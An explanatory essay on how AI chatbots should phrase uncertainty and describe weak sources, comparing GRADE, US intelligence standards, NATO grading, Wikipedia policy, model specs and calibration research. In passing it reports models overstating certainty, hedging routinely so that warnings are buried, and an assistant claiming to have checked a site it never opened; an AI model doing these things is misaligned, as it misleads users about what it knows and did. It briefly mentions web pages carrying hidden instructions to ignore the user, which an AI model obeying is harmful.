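Santesso and colleagues tested their wording in workshops and a survey of 110 people, 72% of whom specialised in review or guideline methods. They planned to revise any statement that more than 40% of respondents found unacceptable. For low-certainty evidence, 52% rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appears" and 57% rejected "suggests". The researchers dropped "appears", which some respondents thought sounded supernatural, and reserved "likely" for moderate certainty. They kept "suggests" for low certainty even though most respondents rejected it, partly because some written comments favoured it. Respondents also complained that "may" was vague because it leaves open the possibility that something won't happen.

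The survey measured whether people found the words acceptable, not whether they understood them. *Using narrative statements to communicate evidence from knowledge syntheses* reports that an earlier version of the wording was well understood in interviews and a randomised trial. According to training slides from Cochrane, the trial took place in five countries and compared different plain-language summaries of reviews, so other improvements in the summaries may partly explain its result. Readers can also understand that "may" is weaker than "probably" without knowing how much weaker, and GRADE deliberately attaches no percentages to either word.

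One change that came out of the survey was to replace "we are uncertain", which respondents thought readers could misinterpret, with "the evidence is uncertain", which they preferred. This change would suit chatbots too, because when a chatbot writes "I'm not sure", the user can't tell whether researchers don't know the answer or the chatbot failed to find it.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

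Intelligence analysts often write about events that no trial can test, such as whether one country will invade another. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives them a fixed vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each term:

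| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" means something different here than in GRADE, where it describes moderately good evidence and has no percentage. An assistant that borrows from both systems could use the word in both senses in one answer.

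Even when a probability word has a fixed range, the reader may not react to it sensibly. In the car seat example, the parent's assistant found one anonymous page and then no entry in the official register, which left the probability of a recall at a little over a quarter. ICD 203 calls that "unlikely". Giving the number is safer when the stakes are this high, because a parent who reads that a dangerous defect is unlikely may stop worrying, although few parents would knowingly accept a one-in-four chance of one.

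ICD 203 also distinguishes an event's estimated likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the estimate. That confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. Suppose two people start with no idea whether a coin is biased. One sees two tosses, with one head, and the other sees 64 tosses, with 32 heads. Both should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, but the second person should be much more confident in that estimate. If the next three tosses all land heads, the first person's estimate should rise to 71% and the second's to only 52%.

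Analysts who use a confidence level such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. The National Intelligence University gives a correct example in a 2019 paper, which ODNI released in 2024. Analysts write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow, and then state in a separate sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgement. The university calls it nonsensical to write that the invasion is almost certain but that confidence is low.

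The second version makes no sense, because low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow's evidence will reduce the probability of an invasion to 50%. Even if the invasion would otherwise be certain, today's probability can't be more than 90% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100%), which is too low for "almost certain". Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) criticise US guidance for treating likelihood and confidence as independent, citing research in which both analysts and other people treated the two as related.

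The agencies have struggled with confidence levels for years. According to a National Intelligence University paper, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes stated confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required the agencies to evaluate how well their reports express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007, but it didn't define the levels either. Senior officials who read the reports were still confused, so the 2015 version required reports to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, but the confusion continued. Agencies agreed that the quality of sources mattered most, but some also considered the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper offers the options of improving the guidance, redefining the levels, replacing them, or changing nothing.

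A default of "moderate" tells readers almost nothing, and a chatbot could easily develop the same habit. Giving the reason for the doubt is more useful than naming a level:

> The manufacturer has probably recalled this seat. My only source is an unsigned web page, and I could not open the official register, so a search there could easily change this estimate.

ODNI also warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. A system of hedges needs this rule because a writer who calls everything uncertain can never be proved wrong.

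### Describing the source in the sentence

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. If anything about a source affects how far readers should trust it, the analyst adds a "source descriptor", a short note on things like the source's access to the facts, expertise, motives, and possible bias or deception. When a sentence names its source with a phrase like "according to", the descriptor should appear in the text as well.

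By this standard, "According to Thomas Germain's website, he won the hot-dog contest" is incomplete because it doesn't mention that Germain wrote the ranking himself.

For longer reports, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources: their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the conclusions, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. An assistant with eight links could write, "Six of these eight pages repeat the same press release." That would help readers more than eight separate descriptions, which wouldn't reveal the common origin.

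When agencies cite a web page, they must also keep a record of it for at least a year, since pages change. The Federation of American Scientists lists a further standard, dated December 2024, on citing public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, this standard covers how to cite social media posts and how analysts should document their use of AI tools.

To protect secrets, agencies remove the sourcing from reports before publishing them, so the public rarely benefits from these descriptions. A chatbot that answers from public web pages has no such reason to leave them out.

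### One grade for the source and another for the report

NATO members grade raw intelligence with a letter and a number, a system that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The letter is for the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The number is for the information's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. Raters should choose the two grades independently.

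If a source with an excellent record reports something that conflicts with everything else the agency knows, the report is graded A5. Either the source has made a rare mistake or the agency has missed something important, and both possibilities are worth investigating. Averaging the two grades into a single score would hide the conflict, because a mediocre source with a plausible story would get the same score.

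In practice, raters don't grade the source and the information independently. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1968 study in which raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and a 1978 study suggesting that they use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources make more true reports. But if the number partly reflects the source's reputation, a reader who combines it with the letter counts that reputation twice. For the one-in-a-thousand claim in the earlier example, that mistake would raise the probability from 1.8% to 24%, as if a second, independent source had confirmed it.

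Readers of the grades are inconsistent too. In a 1975 study, US Army captains judged which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on reports with different grades, and also gave a probability for each grade. In about a third of cases, a captain's two sets of answers contradicted each other or left the order unclear. A 2023 study found that people who judged the same report twice were less consistent when the grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. Kelly and colleagues point out that the study's scoring method may have produced some of that difference, because it tends to give smaller errors for extreme judgements, and matching grades produce the most extreme ones.

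The code was designed for intelligence analysts, but only 62% of the 74 Canadian and British analysts in one of Kelly and colleagues' experiments said they knew its two scales. The public would presumably find "F3" meaningless, so a chatbot that used such grades internally would have to translate them into something like "I know nothing about who runs this website, but the claim is plausible."

### Wikipedia's rule for exceptional claims

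Wikipedia's volunteers write for the public and have no secret sources, so their situation is closer to a chatbot's. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a reliable published source for everything in an article, even if the editor adding it is sure it is true. Exceptional claims require multiple high-quality sources, and a footnote cites Hume's advice that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. Wikipedia's perennial sources list allows lightweight sources for mundane, uncontroversial claims.

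The policy lists four warning signs of an exceptional claim:

- It is surprising or apparently important, but multiple mainstream sources do not cover it.
- Someone has challenged it, and its only support comes from primary sources, self-published ones or ones with an apparent conflict of interest.
- It reports that somebody said something out of character or against an interest they had previously defended.
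- It contradicts the prevailing view among experts or would greatly change mainstream assumptions, especially if its supporters say there is a conspiracy to silence them.

Germain's hot-dog title shows the first sign, and would show the second once another editor questioned it. The policy lets people's own websites serve as sources about themselves, but not for claims that are exceptional, unduly self-serving or about other people. Germain's ranking fails on all three counts, the last because it placed other reporters below him.

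Bixonimania is a harder case because an editor could have cited the Cureus article and two preprints for it. The policy calls for independent sources with a reputation for checking facts, but the editor would have had to notice that the article relied on one of the preprints.

Wikipedia's editors use in-text attribution mainly for opinions and disagreements. If two reliable sources conflict, the article should report both claims and name the source of each. Wikipedia's guidance on when to cite advises against attribution for close paraphrases of plain facts, with the example that the sky is usually blue. Attribution would make an established fact look like one person's view. A chatbot that wrote "according to one website" before every statement would create the same problem, and readers would soon stop noticing the phrase where it matters.

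Wikipedia editors can mark an unsupported statement with a "citation needed" tag, which gives others time to find a source, but the policy requires them to remove unsupported contentious claims about living people immediately. It quotes Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales: "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information." These rules make Wikipedia slow to include true discoveries, such as the one Eliot Higgins made on his blog.

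### What each system does with one weak source

Suppose a company says on its website that its herbal tea prevents migraines. Its evidence is that 12 customers had fewer migraines after drinking the tea, with no comparison group. The table shows how a writer might apply each system's rules to this claim.

| System | Treatment of the claim | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Lower the rating | "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the tea on migraines." |
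| US intelligence directives | Give a judgement and describe the source | "The tea is unlikely to prevent migraines. Our confidence is low, because the only evidence is the seller's own test on 12 customers, with no comparison group." |
| Wikipedia | Leave it out | None |

The GRADE sentence is accurate but omits the most revealing fact, that the only evidence comes from the company selling the tea. A full review would include this in its notes, but a chatbot that copied only the sentence would leave it out. The intelligence version gives readers the most information but is more than twice as long. Wikipedia's approach protects readers who have never heard of the tea, but it doesn't help someone who has seen the advertisement and wants to know whether to believe it.

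The three systems differ because their readers need different things. Patients and doctors must decide on a treatment even when the evidence is poor, so a GRADE review has to report something about every important outcome. Officials may have to act before better information arrives. Encyclopedia editors have no deadline, so they can wait for good sources.

A chatbot gets all three kinds of question. If someone asks for migraine treatments, it should leave the tea out, as Wikipedia would. If someone asks whether this tea works, the intelligence version is best. The chatbot should also describe the source when it relays the anonymous report of a car seat recall. GRADE's wording doesn't suit the recall because it was designed for the effects of treatments, not for whether a single event happened.

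### What the rules take for granted

In GRADE, rating the certainty of the evidence is harder than choosing the words. Software called GRADEpro generates the sentence once reviewers have entered the certainty and the size of the effect. Santesso and colleagues advise authors to edit these sentences, but the only reason they give is that automatic wording could be monotonous. For the rating, Cochrane's handbook recommends that two people assess the evidence independently and agree on every reduction in certainty, and it requires reviewers to document their reasons. Even experts can find GRADE's rules hard to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised. In intelligence work, US agencies must train their analysts in the analytic standards every year.

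An assistant can avoid some of this work by reusing a rating that trained people have already made. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of existing reviews, used the GRADE phrases wherever a review had rated its evidence and otherwise reported only the statistical difference. A chatbot that cites a Cochrane review could keep the reviewers' "probably", although Belem and colleagues found that models often make findings sound more certain when paraphrasing them.

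These systems also allow more time than a chatbot conversation does. A systematic review usually takes months. In a crisis, US analysts may send out a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A chatbot's user has usually acted on the answer or forgotten it by then.

GRADE also requires a defined body of evidence. Reviewers can judge whether studies disagree, or whether some are missing, only after searching for all of them. An assistant may have only five pages, from a search that would have returned different ones a minute later. If those pages agree, the assistant has learned little about whether the whole body of evidence is consistent. It should therefore write "the five pages I found agree" rather than "the evidence shows", unless it is citing a review of all the evidence.

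Finally, each system makes someone responsible for the wording. On Wikipedia, the editor who adds a claim must show that a source supports it, and any other editor can object. Cochrane's reviewers publish their reasons alongside their ratings. US agencies evaluate samples of their reports, and analysts who think a report is biased can complain to an independent ombuds. When a chatbot writes "probably", no particular person chose the word, and the user can rarely find out why it appeared. A developer could record the reasons for each hedge and have people review a sample.

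The reviewers would need to check more than the vocabulary. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests agencies have used: whether a report met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none of them perfect. An assistant's "likely" claims could all pass a check for approved wording even if only 40% of them turned out to be true.

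## Instructions and training that fit wording to evidence

AI developers can give a model written instructions, much as ODNI does for its analysts, to try to make "probably" reflect how likely a claim is. They can also measure how often the model's answers are right and adjust the wording to match.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. The 27 October 2025 version tells models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources. Where people disagree, a model should describe the significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. The section with these instructions does not define "reliable".

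Another section, on uncertainty, instructs the model to mention its doubts whenever they would, or should, affect what the user does. The less certain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more explicit it should be. By default, it should avoid percentages and use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". It should also round numbers it is unsure of. For example, it may write that over 100 species of large animals died out during the last ice age, but not that 127 did.

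OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose a developer gives these outcomes 10, 6, 0, −4 and −20 points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average scores are:

confident answer = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

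hedged answer = 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

With these scores, the model should give no answer below 40%, hedge between 40% and 80%, and answer confidently above 80%. If the penalty for a confident mistake were 200 points, perhaps because the question was about a drug dose, the model should hedge up to 98%.

The ranking doesn't suit every case. It places silence above a hedged wrong answer, but if a parent gets a hedged warning about a car seat recall that never happened, the only harm is an unnecessary phone call. The ranking also leaves out attribution, which can be accurate even if the claim is false.

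### When the only source is weak

OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty: gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, facts that nobody can establish, and predictions. Unreliable sources aren't on the list, though one of the phrases it suggests is "If my sources are correct".

The closest example is a question about why one company, Acme, wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects both an answer that simply states the reason and one that says the reason is hard to say and all just speculation. The approved answer mentions "reports suggesting" a reason, offers another possible one and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. This is much better than the other two, but the reader can't tell whether the "reports" are articles in a financial newspaper or posts by an anonymous investor.

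In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves an answer of "approximately 6,972,807", which the model found on Worldometer, a statistics website that bases its figure on United Nations data. It rejects the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and the population is very unlikely to have grown that much between the census and January 2025. The sources evidently disagree about something other than the date. A better answer would have been:

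> An estimate based on United Nations data puts Paraguay's population at about 7.0 million, but the 2022 census counted 6.1 million. Growth since the census is unlikely to explain the difference.

If a model isn't confident enough in a claim, OpenAI tells it to look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. But OpenAI's rule against lying forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An anonymous report that a car seat is dangerous is probably such information, so the model should mention it. The rule doesn't specify how to word the warning.

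The Model Spec also limits the authority of web pages, but this mainly protects the model from hidden instructions. If a page contains an instruction to ignore the user, the model should normally disregard it. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page contained a false claim but no instructions.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises helps when someone asks how to treat bixonimania, because the question assumes the disease exists, but it helps less when the user describes only sore eyes and a search brings up the disease.

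Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. The current long version dates from 22 January 2026 and is about 23,000 words long, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and to be appropriately sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. But these instructions don't cover how to word an answer when an unreliable website is the only source.

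### Whether models follow the instructions

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often they comply, using 596 short conversations that test 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

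These overall rates don't measure how often ChatGPT handles a weak source well. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the document, so even a separate score for expressing uncertainty would be imprecise. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe left out agentic tasks, such as long searches. They warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The grader is also an OpenAI model, so it may share the errors of the models it grades.

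Users can also ask for more certainty than the evidence allows. *SpecEval* (2025), a test based on the April 2025 version, includes a request to write a comment guaranteeing exam success to a failing student who stays hopeful. The sample answer includes the promise that "success is bound to come your way". No source could support that promise, so a test that checks only citations would miss the problem.

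### Measuring calibration error

Calibration error measures how far the stated confidence of a set of answers is from the share that are right. To calculate it, a researcher groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

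Suppose an assistant gives 20 answers in three kinds of wording, and we know what probability readers take from each.

| Wording | Probability readers take from it | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 95% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 25 points |
| "Probably" | 75% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 15 points |
| "May" | 40% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0 points |

The calibration error is (10 × 25 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 0) / 20, or 16.25 points. The assistant is overconfident, mainly because only seven of its ten unhedged answers are right.

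The assistant could eliminate this calibration error without learning anything about which answers are wrong. Since 12 of the 20 answers are right, it could word every answer so that readers take it as 60% likely to be right. The wording would then no longer help readers choose between the answers.

Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.63 with the original wording and falls to 0.5, the level of chance, if every answer has the same hedge.

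### Rewriting answers to match their accuracy

Linguistic calibration means adjusting a model's wording to convey the right probability. Early work includes a 2022 paper by Lin, Hilton and Evans on teaching models to express uncertainty in words. In 2024, Wang and colleagues adjusted individual hedging words in a specialised field. But a sentence can contain several clues to confidence, and readers can interpret the same word differently.

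*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes RALC, a method that rewrites whole answers after a model has finished them and requires no retraining. The "retrieval" in its name refers to retrieving a set of suitable hedges, not to estimating confidence from retrieved documents.

RALC can start from any of three measures of confidence. The first is how confident the answer sounds, as rated by three small language models. The second is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. The third, which worked best, is how often the model's answers agree. The model answers the same question 20 times, another model groups the answers by meaning, and the share in the largest group becomes the confidence. If 18 of 20 answers give the same date, the confidence is 90%.

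RALC then corrects this figure, using questions with known answers. For each set of questions, Yeh and colleagues used the first 30% to learn the correction and the rest to test it. The correction, known as Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers, c and w:

corrected odds = c × (original odds)^w

A confidence of 90% has odds of 9. If c and w are both 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the odds, which is 3, and halves it to 1.5, so the corrected confidence is 60%. A confidence of 80% becomes 50%.

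To put the corrected figure into words, RALC requires data on how readers interpret each hedge. Yeh and colleagues had language models suggest phrases ranging from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". For each phrase, a model wrote 20 sentences by adding it to plain statements such as "The neighbour is home." The three small models then rated each sentence three times for apparent confidence, producing up to 180 scores per phrase.

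The lexicon stores each phrase's scores as a curve rather than an average. Two phrases might both average 60%, but one could have nearly all its scores between 55% and 65% while the other's range from 30% to 90%. RALC picks the 30 phrases with averages closest to the corrected confidence, then narrows them to the five whose curves have the most similar shape. Another model then rewrites the answer using these five phrases as a guide.

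No people rated the phrases for the lexicon. In a separate check, the three models' ratings of hedged sentences had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from an earlier study. That correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the models' prompt included examples of human ratings from the same study.

### What the rewriting achieved

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open-weight models and three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage in the prompt. The table shows averages for the five models, with agreement as the measure of confidence. "Told to hedge" means that the prompt asked the model to hedge if it was uncertain.

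| Questions | Calibration error, original | Told to hedge | After RALC | Discrimination, original | After RALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20.6 points | 18.0 | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.9 points | 34.7 | 20.3 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 31.6 points | 31.1 | 13.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Telling the models to hedge barely helped. Of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the instruction reduced the error by more than four points in only one, Gemma-4-31B on MMLU. OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty may work better, because OpenAI trains its models to follow it instead of adding a sentence to the prompt. A developer who relies on a prompt instruction should check whether it has any effect.

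RALC cut the calibration error by about half, but the rewritten answers still discriminated between right and wrong answers only slightly better than chance. Much of the improvement evidently came from making the models sound less sure in general. This is clearest when tone is the measure of confidence. On SQuAD 2.0, the error fell by 43%, but discrimination remained at about 0.49. The correction itself can't improve discrimination because, as long as w is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one stays above it.

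Yeh and colleagues also measured how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake scores worse if readers agree on how confident it sounded. RALC usually improved this score, but for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU it raised the score from 0.58 to 1.12 with tone as the measure of confidence and to 1.33 with word probabilities. The same three models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so the results show that RALC can score well when those models do the judging. A test with human readers could turn out differently.

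A correction based on one kind of question may work less well on others. When Yeh and colleagues used the MMLU correction on SQuAD 2.0, the error fell by 31%, compared with 59% for SQuAD's own correction. The models were overconfident on all three question sets, so a correction from one set still moved them in the right direction on the others. On questions where a model was already too cautious, the same correction could make its wording even less accurate.

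### Consistent answers from a wrong source

A model that gives the same answer 20 times may be wrong every time. On TruthfulQA, the largest group of matching answers contained 81% of the answers on average, but only 49% of the models' chosen answers were right. On SQuAD 2.0, the figures were 88% and 56%. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, which may explain part of that gap.

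Web searches can produce the same problem. In May 2024, a model that had read only the abstract of the bixonimania trial would probably have named blue light as the cause every time, giving an agreement score of 100%. Even after a correction, the answer might be "Blue light probably causes bixonimania", which questions the cause but wrongly treats the disease as real.

Whether an answer based on a page is correct depends on whether the page is right and whether the model reads it correctly. If the page has a 40% chance of being right and the model has a 98% chance of reading it correctly, the answer has roughly a 39% chance of being correct, ignoring the rare cases where a misreading happens to produce the truth. Repeated answers from the same page help estimate how reliably the model reads it, but give almost no information about whether the page is right.

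A general correction can hide this problem even when its calibration error is zero. Suppose 1,000 answers all have perfect agreement scores. Of these, 800 come from official registers and similar sources, and 95% of those answers are right. The other 200 come from anonymous pages, and 40% of those answers are right.

| Source of the answers | Answers | Actually right | Confidence after a general correction | Gap |
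|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registers and similar | 800 | 95% | 84% | 11 points too low |
| Anonymous pages | 200 | 40% | 84% | 44 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 84% | 0 |

The correction is based only on the agreement score, so it gives both groups the average accuracy of 84%. The assistant would write "very likely" for both a register's recall notice and an anonymous rumour. A researcher who calculated the error separately for each type of source would find an average gap of 17.6 points.

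The developer therefore needs to include source quality in the estimate. The simplest way is to learn a separate correction for each type of source. A more flexible formula could combine the agreement score with the site's record on similar claims, whether there is independent evidence, and how surprising the claim is. A domain rating could be one of several inputs.

Such a system would need training examples from weak sources whose claims people have since checked. Exposed hoaxes and retracted papers provide plenty of false claims. The developer would also need weak-looking sources that turned out to be right, such as Eliot Higgins's blog, or the system would learn to dismiss every outsider. The mix should resemble what users encounter, because a training set with too many hoaxes would make the system too cautious.

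### The cost of routine hedging

A hedge is informative only if the assistant uses it more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Even if an assistant is often wrong, hedging everything doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. The table compares hedging nearly everything with hedging more selectively, assuming that 60% of the assistant's answers are right.

| Habit | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Chance a hedged answer is right | Chance an unhedged answer is right |
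|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective | 20% | 80% | 27% | 86% |

If a model hedges right and wrong answers equally often, readers can't use a hedge to judge whether an answer is right. But if it hedges 80% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, a hedge divides the odds that an answer is right by four, and the absence of a hedge multiplies them by four. Hedging more of the right answers unnecessarily makes the needed hedges less informative.

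Routine hedges can also hide the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs to know whether they have a known interaction. Three sentences about individual circumstances, the limits of AI and the importance of professional advice could bury a clear warning from a reliable reference book. A general notice that the assistant makes mistakes is reasonable, but it can appear once in the app instead of in every answer.

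OpenAI reports in its release notes that the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. This is a sensible aim, but users usually can't tell which caveats were necessary, and they may be satisfied with a confident answer until it turns out to be wrong. A developer should therefore check whether an update removes more hedges from right answers than from wrong ones.

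Defenders of hedging can reply that the problem is vagueness. Suppose an assistant's only source for a swimming pool's closure is a post on a residents' forum. The assistant has also looked for a notice on the council's website and found none. Here is the same sentence with a routine hedge and with a specific one:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The swimming pool will close in June for nine months. |
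| Routine hedge | It seems that the swimming pool may close at some point around June, possibly for several months, although plans can change and this information might not be accurate. |
| Specific hedge | According to one post on a residents' forum, the swimming pool will close in June for nine months. The council's website has no notice of a closure. |

The specific version is one word shorter than the routine one. It keeps the nine months, which were clear in the post but are vague in the routine version. It also gives swimmers the reason for doubting the claim and someone to ask. The routine version is general enough to fit almost any forecast, so it leaves out that the assistant looked for a notice.

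RALC would at best have produced "The swimming pool will probably close in June for nine months." That sentence is useful if the probability is right, but it doesn't mention the forum. An assistant can combine the two approaches by using a calibrated estimate to decide whether the claim needs a hedge and how strong the hedge should be, and using its search record to give the reason.

A specific hedge adds factual claims that can be wrong. If the assistant says the council's website "has no notice of a closure" but never opened the site, it has invented that statement, and the answer looks better researched than it was. The developer can check such statements against the log of searches and page visits.

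An answer with 12 specific hedges would be tiring to read. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to include a doubt if it should change what the user does. OpenAI allows a qualifier either beside the uncertain part of an answer or at the end. In a long answer about the pool's prices, opening hours and closure, a final note that "some details may be inaccurate" would cast doubt on all three. The assistant should mention the forum in the sentence about the closure, and it can state the prices and opening hours without a hedge if they come from the pool's own current timetable.

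## What readers do with citations and expressions of doubt

Careful wording helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI-generated answers with and without links, warnings or expressions of doubt. Some measured how much people trusted the answers, while others used the more useful measure of how often people believed the correct ones.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

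Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. A warning therefore succeeds if readers believe fewer false claims and no fewer true ones. The invented numbers in the table show why average trust can't measure this. In this example, an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true.

| Version (invented numbers) | True claims believed | False claims believed | All claims believed | Claims judged correctly |
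|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
| General warning on every claim | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| Specific warning on doubtful claims | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 84 |

Both warnings make readers believe ten fewer claims. With the general warning, eight of those ten are true, so readers end up wrong more often than before, whereas with the specific warning all ten are false. The two warnings could easily look equally effective in a survey that asked only how much people trusted the assistant.

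People can also be badly misled by a system without trusting it any less. In the first experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 90 people compared pairs of cars using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. On a question that the AI tool often got wrong, 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated their results as almost equally reliable.

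### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions. Five were about disputed policies such as gun control, and four were about inflation, vaccines, climate change and jobs lost to AI. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the average of those ratings was its trust score. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but Li and Aral randomly varied how it appeared.

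Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. These effects are small. The increase in trust is about 1.5% of the scale's range.

For seven of the questions, the researchers also made versions with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust in these versions was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invented or broken. But the experiment tested only one bad link per answer, and people might put less trust in an answer whose links are all bad.

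The researchers left the other two questions out of this comparison because Google's original answers were already wrong. The answer on fighting inflation listed measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still significantly raised trust in that answer.

People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each question and made 0.33 more clicks. The click count includes all clicks on the page, including those on the rating buttons, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. Any checking they did was not very effective. A bad link made no significant difference to trust, even in the first answer participants saw, which they paid most attention to.

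Li and Aral also report that each extra point of trust in an answer went with 0.11 more clicks and about one second less spent on it. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks or time, so we can infer very little from it about how carefully someone reads.

In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance.

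Some participants received relevant citations, while others received random ones taken from other people's questions. The published results imply that relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The smaller increase could be due to chance, although the researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

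Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants checked citations this way for only about 10% of the answers that had them, and they tended to trust those answers less. They may have checked answers they already doubted, so checking didn't necessarily lower their trust. When people checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. But discovering an irrelevant citation didn't noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

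### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

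The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other results. The final column is calculated on the assumption that people would respond the same way to a more accurate assistant.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | The same, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
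| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
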